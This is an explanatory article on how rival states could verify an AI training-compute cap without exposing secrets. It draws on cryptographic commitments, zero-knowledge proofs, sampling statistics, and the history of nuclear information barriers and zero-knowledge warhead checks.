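# Verifying limits on AI without revealing secrets: information barriers, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

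## What must be proved, and what must stay secret?

Verification is how each side in an arms-control agreement checks that the other keeps its promises. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to design it for artificial intelligence, expecting that states might one day agree to limit the most powerful systems but would not trust each other to comply. This is difficult because the evidence of compliance is in the same machines and files as secrets a state wants to keep from its rivals. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first, because states would not reveal their warhead designs, and some of the proposed methods come from their work. Others come from cryptography, security features in chips, and devices that record network traffic. Nobody knows yet how well these methods would work between hostile states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports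 expert estimates for checks built into AI hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

Suppose two rival states agree that nobody under their control will train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. Each state is both a prover, which must show that it keeps to the cap, and a verifier, which checks the other's claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this cap in a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the United States and China to lead a halt in progress toward superhuman AI. The cap is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train.

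The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. The largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take two years at full speed to reach the cap. A thousand H100s at half speed would take 23 days. A data centre with 100,000 would take less than six hours and could then return to its ordinary work.

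### Rules and secrets

A compute cap is about the simplest rule two states could choose, but even a cap needs detailed terms. Scher and colleagues count further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning, as training, limit it to a tenth of the main cap, and require advance reports of any run above 10²² FLOP. Other rules would govern what the machines do in more detail. The states might permit only inference (running existing models), only approved models, or only approved training methods; the draft has a whitelist of methods for mid-sized runs. They might also forbid a capability, such as useful help with biological weapons, whatever the size of the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, add limits on military models and duties to disclose or share.

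Baker and colleagues argue that most of the verifier's work is the same under all these rules. The verifier must establish which models, data and code the prover really used, then test them. A compute cap, however, is a proxy for danger that becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today, so their draft also restricts AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions.

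The prover has a good deal to hide. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. The architecture (how the model's parts fit together) and the training methods would help a rival build its own. Training data can include private or classified material, and fine-tuning for military use would show what the armed forces want from AI. A state also has reason to hide how many chips it has, where they are and how heavily it uses them.

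Opinions differ on how much that scale matters. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership and location of data centres less sensitive than what runs inside them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks openness and security conflict most where location or computing capacity could reveal something else of strategic value. The two views are compatible if lasting facts are treated separately from changing ones. A rival has probably already found a large data centre by satellite, but it would learn something new if it were told that work inside had surged just before a crisis.

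### The disclosure dilemma

Political scientists described this conflict before anyone applied it to AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom limit their arms when both sides would save money by it. They argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also see things unrelated to cheating. A check must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it shifts the balance of power. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

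They work it out in a model with two states, one of which could arm in secret. In each period an attempt costs that state *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ, which rises with the openness of the first. The deal deters secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides a conflict or an arms race, G is how much more the cheater would gain from new arms than from being punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The condition sets a minimum level of openness, τ, below which a promise not to arm is not credible. τ also has a maximum, because the monitoring state does better in a conflict the more it has learned, and past some point it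 would rather use its knowledge than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

Inspectors need to see more when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to pass off as civilian. A state can safely show them less when the activity shares a building with other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which happens slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which could be done at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives tests. A compute cap resembles the first ban in that large data centres are hard to hide. It resembles the second in that a forbidden training run inside one can be over in hours, on chips that also handle the state's most valuable secrets.

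Historical cases give the theory some support. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Iraq obstructed inspections even after it suspended its weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks prevail because any inspection strict enough to satisfy them would be unsafe for the other side to accept. The dispute remains open because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves.

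In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether the parties are complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result explains much of the interest in secret-preserving checks. Every real instrument reveals more than that, but one that detects more cheating without exposing more secrets raises the level of temptation at which a deal is still possible, so it may allow a deal where there was none.

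### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals. A state that wants to break the cap has to thwart at least one of them.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must confirm | How a state could break the 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work happened as declared | It reports a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as one of 8 × 10²³ |
| 1.B | Declared work follows the rules | It openly reports several runs below the cap and hopes the verifier overlooks that each continues the last |
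| 2.A | Known data centres did no undeclared work | It trains on chips that it reports as idle |
| 2.B | There are no hidden data centres | It builds a site that the verifier does not know about |

In this scheme, a state can declare something without showing it. The prover can put its weights and code into sealed equipment that outputs only a verdict.

If all four claims hold, the prover must have complied. But a sensible cheater will violate whichever one carries the least risk of detection, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Hidden sites may be that part, because cryptography cannot find a building. That work falls to satellites, supply-chain records and intelligence services. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single open analysis to conclude that outsiders can detect a facility the size of 10,000 H100s, and concedes that this does not establish the smallest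 site they could detect. A site with 1,000 H100s would exceed the cap in 23 days.

Baker and colleagues also want to oversee computing on a larger scale than this cap. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips used over several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the amount the two states have agreed to allow. A method that met their goal could therefore miss a serious violation of this cap.

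### Fixing a record without showing it

If the verifier is to check a declaration later without reading it now, the prover must be unable to rewrite its records in the meantime. A hash function takes care of that. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a quite different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A prover that hands over the hash of its training log has made a commitment: the log is fixed, and still hidden. (In practice the prover mixes in a long random number first, since a rival could otherwise guess at the contents and hash the guesses.)

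A data centre produces millions of records, and the verifier will want to open only a few. So the prover hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This last hash, called the Merkle root, commits the prover to every record at once. To show later that one record out of a million belongs to the set, the prover supplies that record and about twenty hashes, from which the verifier can recompute the root. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on a data centre's cables to hash everything that goes in or out, so that the verifier holds commitments it can challenge at any time.

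A commitment prevents a prover from changing a log after learning which page the verifier wants to see. It doesn't show that the log is accurate, because a prover can commit to a forged log as easily as to a real one.

Opening a record also means that a person or a trusted machine reads it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined it as a proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true. For example, a woman has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He shows her one ball, puts both behind his back, brings one out and asks whether he switched them. They repeat this twenty times.

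- **Completeness** means that a true claim convinces. If the colours differ, she answers correctly every time.
- **Soundness** means that a false claim almost never does. If the balls are the same colour she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times running is about one in a million.
- **Zero knowledge** means that he learns nothing else, for instance which ball is red. The formal test is whether he could have produced the record of the game without her. He could, by tossing coins and writing down the right answers.

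Goldwasser and colleagues require a proof to stay zero-knowledge even when the verifier breaks the rules, which matters a great deal between rivals. If the friend slips in a third ball of his own, for example, her answer tells him whether its colour matches, something she never agreed to reveal.

For the compute cap, the statement to prove might be that the records behind a given Merkle root describe a training run of fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The root and the cap are public, and the records stay secret. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the secret part the witness. In 2026 it was still collecting candidate schemes for such proofs. This kind of proof doesn't cover a run whose records were never added to the Merkle tree.

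### How many checks are enough

Where a full proof costs too much, the verifier can check records at random. Say a share *p* of them is false. One random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The verifier therefore catches at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier making 3,200 checks would catch misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records about 96 per cent of the time. In their formula, this detection rate does not depend on the total number of records, which makes sampling attractive for very large sites.

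Checking a sample of records is less efficient than it looks. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so one forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations takes up 0.06 per cent of its work. If each record covers an equal share of that work, 3,200 checks would catch the run about 87 per cent of the time. At a bigger site, the run would be a smaller share of the work, so the same number of checks would be less likely to catch it. If the prover could confine the falsification to one of a million records, 3,200 checks would find it about once in 300 attempts.

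*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula with forged training runs. The forger skipped part of each run and committed the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as both the start and the end of every skipped segment. The verifier then re-ran ten segments chosen at random. With 30 per cent of the work skipped, the formula predicts that at most 3 per cent of forgeries will pass, and 2 to 4 per cent did. With 10 per cent skipped, the predicted limit is 35 per cent, and the measured rates were 31 to 49 per cent. The highest rate, 22 of 45 forgeries for one type of network, was mostly due to chance, because in 21 of those 22 the verifier's random draw missed every skipped segment. This forgery was crude, though, and any skipped segment was bound to fail when the verifier re-ran it, which the formula assumes is true of every false record.

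Whether 87 or 96 per cent is enough depends on the kind of cheat one expects. Cryptographers had usually designed protocols against either semi-honest parties, which follow the rules but try to learn from what they see, or malicious parties, which will do anything. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought many parties in business and diplomacy behave this way. Against such an opponent, a protocol only needs to detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random, which gives ε = 1/2. If the first party prepares ten copies and the other opens nine, ε rises to 9/10.

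This kind of deterrence works well for the cap, because a state that expects sanctions or a renewed arms race if its cheating is discovered has little reason to gamble on a 13 per cent chance of escape. It works less well for protecting the prover's secrets from the verifier. Aumann and Lindell say explicitly that a cheat who succeeds may obtain the other side's private data, and a rival that steals the weights once has them for good. The prover will therefore want to be much more certain that its secrets are safe than the verifier needs to be that the cap is being kept. Deterrence also fails against a state that no longer minds exposure. Scher and colleagues admit that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips an open violation would take less than six hours.

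## How did nuclear information barriers work, and how well?

In the 1990s, weapons laboratories in the United States and Russia faced the same conflict between proof and secrecy. Each side wanted to confirm that the other's sealed containers held parts of nuclear weapons, without revealing how its own weapons worked. They developed information barriers, which are equipment and procedures that take a secret measurement and release only an agreed result, usually a green or red light. In the nuclear literature, the prover is the "host" and the verifier is the "inspector". Several barriers worked in demonstrations, but getting both sides to trust the same machine was much harder.

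### What the radiation reveals

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, some of which escape through a weapon's casing. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, explain how this works for plutonium. Plutonium-240 has a gamma line at 642.4 keV (thousand electronvolts), between two lines of plutonium-239, and the relative strength of the lines gives the ratio of the isotopes. Neutrons indicate the mass. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and can release several neutrons at once, so a counter can estimate how much there is from how often two or three arrive together. Shape also affects the gamma measurement, because 2.4 mm of plutonium stops half of all gamma rays at 600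 keV, so a thin shell gives a different reading from a solid lump.

In July 1989, American scientists became the first foreigners to measure the radiation of an operational nuclear warhead. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, recounts these Black Sea experiments, which Soviet scientists and an American campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, ran although the US government discouraged them. The Americans placed a detector about 70 cm from a cruise-missile warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* for some 20 minutes. The spectrum showed plutonium-239 and highly enriched uranium, and gamma rays from uranium-232 indicated that the uranium had once been reactor fuel. Most analysts think this reading gave away no sensitive design details. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that only one reading was taken because measurements from several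 distances might have revealed the weapon's separate stages and the gap between them.

Measuring from farther away protected the warhead's design but revealed little. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector flew past the ship at 30 and 80 metres and detected a neutron source, with a stated confidence of at least 95 per cent, but the measurements could not identify the type of warhead. To learn more, an inspector has to bring a good detector close to the weapon, which requires a way to hide the data it collects.

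### From the detector to the light

The best-documented American barrier was meant for a planned store at Mayak, Russia, which would hold up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium. The United States was supporting the store's construction, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, but Russia classified the material's mass and isotopic composition. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999) describes an instrument that would keep both secret.

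An operator places the container among three detectors, two for gamma rays and one for neutrons. Shielded cables carry the raw signals to a metal cabinet that blocks radio emissions. Inside, four small computers turn the signals into physical quantities such as isotopic ratios. They keep data only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A fifth computer compares each quantity with a threshold in read-only memory and outputs yes or no.

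These answers contain no secrets, but they come from a computer that has just handled some. They therefore pass through a data barrier, which is simple hardware that no software can reprogram. Each answer goes through a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit. The flip-flop can change only once per measurement, which stops a computer from sending a longer message by blinking the lights in code. Optical fibres then carry the answers to the display, and nothing can travel back along them. The display has eight red and eight green lights. Six pairs show the results, and the other four lights show the state of the machine.

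A separate unit called the security watchdog, built from relays with no chips or software, controls the power. If anyone opens the cabinet, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. About 20 seconds later it restores the power, but only if no secret item is in place. It treats any container as secret unless the container has been modified so that it doesn't press a switch. With an unclassified sample in place, the verifier can open the cabinet and study the full data. The five computers receive no signal about which mode the machine is in, so they should treat a test sample and a weapon part alike. This separation mainly benefits the verifier, whereas most of the other features protect the prover.

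Close, MacArthur and Nicholas (2001), in *Information Barriers*, argue for measuring as accurately as possible and then hiding the result, rather than using a cruder detector that records less, because a blurred measurement leads to more false verdicts. They trace the idea to an instrument from the early 1980s for centrifuge plants, which showed international inspectors only whether the uranium in a pipe was confirmed as low-enriched.

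The American system tested six agreed properties of the object, called attributes. The thresholds are public, but the two items in the table are invented.

| Attribute | Condition for a green light | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma peaks at five standard deviations | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Plutonium mass | Above 500 g | 2,120 g | 2,120 g |
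| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 | 1985 | 1985 |
| No oxide | Neutron and gamma tests do not both indicate oxide | Metal | Metal |
| Symmetry | No detector bank more than 15% from the mean of all eight | 6% | 28% |

To find the mass, the system combines two measurements. Suppose the neutron counter measures 120 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma detector measures a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The item then contains 120 / 0.06 = 2,000 g of plutonium-239, or 2,120 g of plutonium in all if one ignores the minor isotopes. To test symmetry, the system compares the counts from eight banks of neutron detectors around the item. Suppose the banks around Item A record between 940 and 1,060 neutrons, with a mean of 1,000. The largest deviation from the mean is 6 per cent, and Item A passes every test. Around Item B, seven banks record 960 neutrons and one records 1,280, which is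 28 per cent above the mean of 1,000. Item B therefore gets five green lights and one red light, which would look the same if the deviation were 16 per cent or 60 per cent.

Loose thresholds protect secrets but make the tests weaker evidence that an object came from a weapon. The United States has declassified the fact that all its plutonium weapon cores, or pits, contain at least 500 g of plutonium, so a 500 g threshold reveals nothing new. But a symmetrical 600 g ball of old weapon-grade plutonium metal that had never been in a weapon would also pass all six tests. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that an attribute check loses its relevance if the thresholds are too far from the true values.

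A Russian delegation watched the system measure a real pit at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001), the system confirmed the declared characteristics and released no classified information. The Americans also measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the full data on view, then repeated the measurement on one the Russians chose, with only the lights showing. But the machine belonged to the Americans and was in their laboratory. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser recalls a Russian inspector saying in the early 2000s that such a green light proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

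### Attribute checks and template checks

An attribute check tests whether an object has agreed properties, while a template check tests whether it matches a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. Kane, Lemley and colleagues note that both checks can use the same measurements, but a template check must store data from the reference object.

A template can be simple. The leading American system, TRIS, reduces the gamma spectrum to 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). TRIS builds on a system that the Pantex weapons plant had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in containers. Another American instrument, which had no information barrier, recorded neutrons as well as gamma rays and distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test, according to *The Challenge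 of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser).

Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, because a fake has to reproduce a whole pattern rather than just exceed the few limits set by an attribute check. A template can also identify a particular type of warhead. But if the prover supplies a fake as the reference object, every later fake of the same kind will pass. The usual remedy is for the verifier to pick a reference warhead at random from deployed missiles, where a state is unlikely to keep dummies. Both sides must then guard the secret template for years, the prover against theft and the verifier against substitution. An attribute check needs no stored template, and the verifier can test the instrument with unclassified plutonium. For these reasons, and because a system was needed at Mayak, most researchers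 turned to attributes in the 1990s.

### The Trilateral Initiative and its successors

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to place surplus weapon material under permanent IAEA monitoring. According to Cliff and colleagues, the parties considered four levels of ambition and settled on the second, under which the IAEA would accept plutonium in secret forms without trying to prove that it came from warheads. They rejected the higher levels, which would have involved confirming that origin or tracking weapons from the time they left their missiles, because they thought the security risks too great.

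Three attributes were enough for this claim: the presence of plutonium, an isotopic ratio below 0.1 and a mass above an agreed threshold. The technical experts specified a machine, the AVNG, to check all three. The Initiative ended in 2002 before anyone had built it, but Russian and American laboratories kept working on it, and in June 2009 the Russians demonstrated a working AVNG at Sarov, their main weapons laboratory.

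*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke et al., 2010) describes the three days of tests. The thresholds were 2 kg of plutonium and an isotopic ratio of 0.10. A 3.5 kg plutonium source with a ratio of 0.07 turned all three lights green. A 1 kg source with the same ratio failed on mass, and a 1 kg source with a ratio of 0.25 failed on both mass and isotopes. The operators also tested a decoy of californium and europium, which emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time, and the system shut itself down when the operators opened a door or cut the power. The paper lists no measurement of a fourth plutonium source, which was exactly on both thresholds, so the results do not show how the AVNG handled such an object.

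The American observers watched each morning's measurements on video that afternoon, from a conference room in an open area. To check that the recording was fresh, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the film. They also telephoned requests to smile and wave at the camera. These precautions made it hard to substitute an old film, but could not reveal a hidden switch in the equipment.

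Britain and Norway began working together on verifying disarmament in 2007. Their joint report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), presents this as the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help other states acquire weapons, so a leak to Norway would have been a treaty problem as well as a loss to Britain. The two countries designed a battery-powered barrier together, and each built a copy. In June 2009 they tested both copies in an exercise in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium of an imaginary bomb, and both barriers identified it correctly. The inspectors did not authenticate the equipment that the host had supplied for the exercise.

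Yan and Glaser report that in 2011 a Chinese weapons institute completed its own information barrier for six plutonium attributes, similar in function to the American one. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for an AI agreement, have therefore each worked separately on this kind of instrument.

### Two kinds of trust in one machine

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two requirements for the measuring instrument. Equipment certification assures the prover that the instrument leaks nothing beyond the agreed result, and equipment authentication assures the verifier that its readings are true. Either would be fairly easy to achieve on its own. The verifier can trust a machine it brings itself, but the prover then has to worry about a hidden memory or transmitter. If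 the prover supplies the machine, a hidden switch might make it show a pass on demand. An American exercise in 1967 had already shown this second danger. According to Cliff and colleagues, it found that if inspectors had to analyse uranium in the host's laboratory, the host could make it appear up to 5 per cent richer in uranium-235 than it was.

The conflict is greatest after the machine has measured a real weapon. Both sides can take the machine apart before then, but afterwards the prover treats the detector and computers as secret because they may retain traces of the data, so the verifier can no longer examine the machine that produced the verdict. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, wanted as many parts as possible to return to unclassified status but doubted that a whole system could.

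Secrecy also makes ordinary faults hard to repair. In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) report that two American prototypes had intermittent problems that occurred only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available. They suggested a display of error codes that only the host could see. This would help with repairs, but it would add another path through the barrier, and the verifier would need to be sure the host could not use it to interfere.

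No accepted method can prove that an electronic device has no hidden flaw. Tests show how it behaves only under the conditions testers think to try, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that nobody would try, such as an odd sequence of button presses. The alternative is to examine the circuits, but a processor from the early 1990s has millions of transistors and a current one has billions. Kütt and Glaser also found that many earlier barriers relied on chips or software whose designs were proprietary. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) accept that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence, and rely on many layers of partial assurance.

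Certification can't prevent every leak, because even a flawless barrier can reveal secrets through its agreed answer. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, simulated a barrier that displays only "valid" or "invalid". The object contained caesium-137 and a second isotope. The secret was the second isotope's identity, which had two possibilities and so amounted to at most one bit of information. The verdict revealed very little of it when the range of acceptable radiation counts was narrow, but a wider range could reveal nearly 0.8 of a bit in the worst case, which depends on what the verifier already believes. A prover therefore has to work out how much the answer could reveal before agreeing to the question.

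### Joint design, random choice and old chips

One response is to design the machine together. American experts helped specify the AVNG and reviewed its plans and test results over several years, so at Sarov they recognised every component. Its measurement computer, like those in the earlier American system, received no information about whether an item was secret. Joint design makes it hard to hide a flaw in the plans, but it gives less protection against a flaw added later, when one side builds the machine or buys the parts.

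Random choice addresses that gap. Suppose the prover delivers ten identical units, and the verifier randomly picks nine to take home and dismantle, leaving one for the inspection. If the prover has tampered with one unit, there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will be the one left. Aumann and Lindell used the same method with scrambled computations. The prover can let the verifier keep the other nine because they have never been exposed to secret information. The Trilateral Initiative's experts preferred a version of this scheme to having the IAEA supply the machines, partly because they expected the states' review of IAEA equipment to take up to 18 months. In the British-Norwegian design, the verifier could ask the host to swap modules and then inspect the ones removed. Even after a measurement, every module except the one that had processed the data could be available for inspection.

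But random choice works only if the verifier can recognise tampering. If all ten units contain the same faulty chip and no laboratory can find the fault, the verifier gains nothing by choosing among them.

Kütt and Glaser therefore tried to make the processor simple enough to examine completely. They built a template system around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. A manufacturer in the 1970s could also hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed.

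Their device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them into twelve energy bins. It then compares each measured count *M* with the template's count *T* by a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A perfect match scores zero. If the template has 10,000 counts in one bin and the object gives 11,000, that bin alone adds 1,000² / 10,000 = 100 to the score, which is the limit Kütt and Glaser provisionally set for a pass. They tested the device with a cobalt-60 source as the genuine object and the same source with a little caesium-137 as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the two objects' scores were clearly separate. All the software fits in about 4,000 bytes.

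This shows that the calculation needs very little computing power, and it removes one of the main reasons for distrust, but the device is not yet trustworthy. It also contains a modern power module and a converter that turns the detector's pulses into numbers, and a hidden switch in either could distort the result before it reached the processor. Kütt and Glaser still needed a way to confirm that a particular 6502 was genuine, and proposed X-ray microscopy. They had tested the device only on laboratory sources, and the template would still have to be kept secret. The approach is also hard to apply to AI, where the chips under suspicion are among the most complex ever made. Glaser and other researchers have also tried to avoid the problem with physical zero-knowledge methods, in which the detector never records the secret.

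### Why no treaty used them

Information barriers had been in development for about thirty years by 2019, but Kütt and Glaser could find none that a host was willing to use on secret items and that also gave an inspector high confidence in the result. Inspectors under the two main US-Russian treaties, START and New START, used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Reinhardt and colleagues note that the treaties' procedures included no measurements of actual warheads.

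The main projects ended for political reasons before the machines had a final test. After the Black Sea experiments, the two governments left sea-launched cruise missiles out of START. In a 1990 joint statement, they accepted a limit of 880 deployed long-range nuclear missiles of this type and agreed to declare their planned deployments each year. They indefinitely postponed designing a way to verify the limit. At Mayak, according to Yan and Glaser, Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted to unclassified forms. This made the barrier unnecessary, but it made it impossible to verify that the plutonium had come from weapons.

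The Trilateral Initiative failed for several reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its own into 2 kg balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, considers the loss of political will the biggest obstacle. The parties also had not settled costs, the conditions for ending monitoring or how to authenticate equipment, but he thinks they probably could have with more time. The Initiative's working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification.

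Kütt and Glaser argue instead that persistent distrust of hardware and software has prevented the use of warhead measurements in arms control. The dispute remains unsettled because no government ever had to decide whether to rely on a finished barrier under a binding treaty. The working group's confidence deserves some caution, since its task was limited to a modest claim about plutonium and it finished without an agreed way to authenticate the equipment. Mayhew's explanation fits the events of 2002 better, but even a state that wanted an agreement would have had to answer the Russian inspector's remark about the battery.

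## Can a warhead be checked without measuring anything secret?

An information barrier records a secret and then hides it, so both sides have to trust the machine. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a measurement that never records the secret. Like other template checks, it compares the warhead with a reference, but if the two match, the detectors end up showing a number that both sides already knew. The method has worked in the laboratory on blocks of metal. Other physicists have developed methods that catch more kinds of fake but protect the secret less completely.

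### Marbles and neutrons

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him what it is. If each cup holds 37, she privately puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, Alice pours, and Bob counts 100 marbles in each. He already expected 100, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles were in the cups.

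In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of marbles. A generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 MeV (million electronvolts) through the warhead at an array of detectors. Dense parts block more of them, so the counts form an image of the interior, which the verifier must not see. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure:

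1. The verifier obtains a reference warhead, for example by picking one at random at a missile base, and both sides guard it from then on.
2. They agree on a number, *N*max, which is the count a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The verifier announces the angles and detector positions she wants to measure.
4. The prover, who knows the design, works out the count to expect at each position. In private, it exposes each detector to neutrons until the detector already holds the difference between that count and *N*max. It prepares two such sets, which should be identical.
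5. The verifier chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item.
6. Both items go in front of the beam. If they are the same, the exposure tops up every detector to about *N*max.

Suppose *N*max is 1,000. A detector behind a thick part might count 300 neutrons, so the prover preloads it with 700. A detector behind a thin part might count 800, so its preload is 200. Together the preloads form a negative of the warhead's image. They are as secret as the design, so the prover keeps the detectors under an opaque cover until the exposure ends.

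Each detector is a glass tube of gel with tiny droplets of superheated liquid and no electronics. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can make it boil into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so they accumulate over successive exposures, and a camera counts them at the end.

### The odds of getting away with it

Suppose Alice's second cup really holds 30 marbles. If she puts 63 in both buckets, Bob counts 100 and 93. She could instead put 70 in one bucket and 63 in the other. Bob then counts 100 in both if he sends the cup of 30 to the bucket with 70, but 107 and 93 if he sends it to the other. She has to fill the buckets before he chooses, so he catches her half the time.

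A prover with a fake warhead has the same problem. It can prepare one set of detectors as the negative of the fake, but it cannot control which item the verifier will use that set on. After *n* rounds with fresh detectors and fresh choices, the verifier catches the fake with probability

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is 50 per cent after one round and 31/32, or about 97 per cent, after five.

Testing many items together is quicker. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 items and a reference, with 26 negatives that the verifier assigns at random. A single fake passes only if it is paired with its own negative, so the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching it in one session.

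These figures assume that the inspector always detects a wrong pairing. But neutron counts fluctuate, and a small mismatch can look like noise. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, therefore add a term β, the chance that a wrong pairing still looks right. With ten objects, one of them the reference, and β at 10 per cent, a cheating prover escapes detection with probability 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10), or 19 per cent. The result is the same whether one of the nine inspected items is a fake or all of them are. The prover could also preload every detector halfway between the fake and the reference, so that each item is off by only a little, but more rounds would expose that too.

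### Why the noise must also be empty

Even if every detector averages *N*max, the variation in its counts can reveal information. Neutrons arrive at random, and a count with an expected value of *N* typically varies by about √*N* from one measurement to the next (a Poisson distribution). Suppose the prover put exactly 700 bubbles in the first detector and 200 in the second. Both would average 1,000 after the exposure, but the first would vary by about √300, or 17, and the second by about √800, or 28. A verifier who saw enough measurements could reconstruct the image from the size of each detector's fluctuations.

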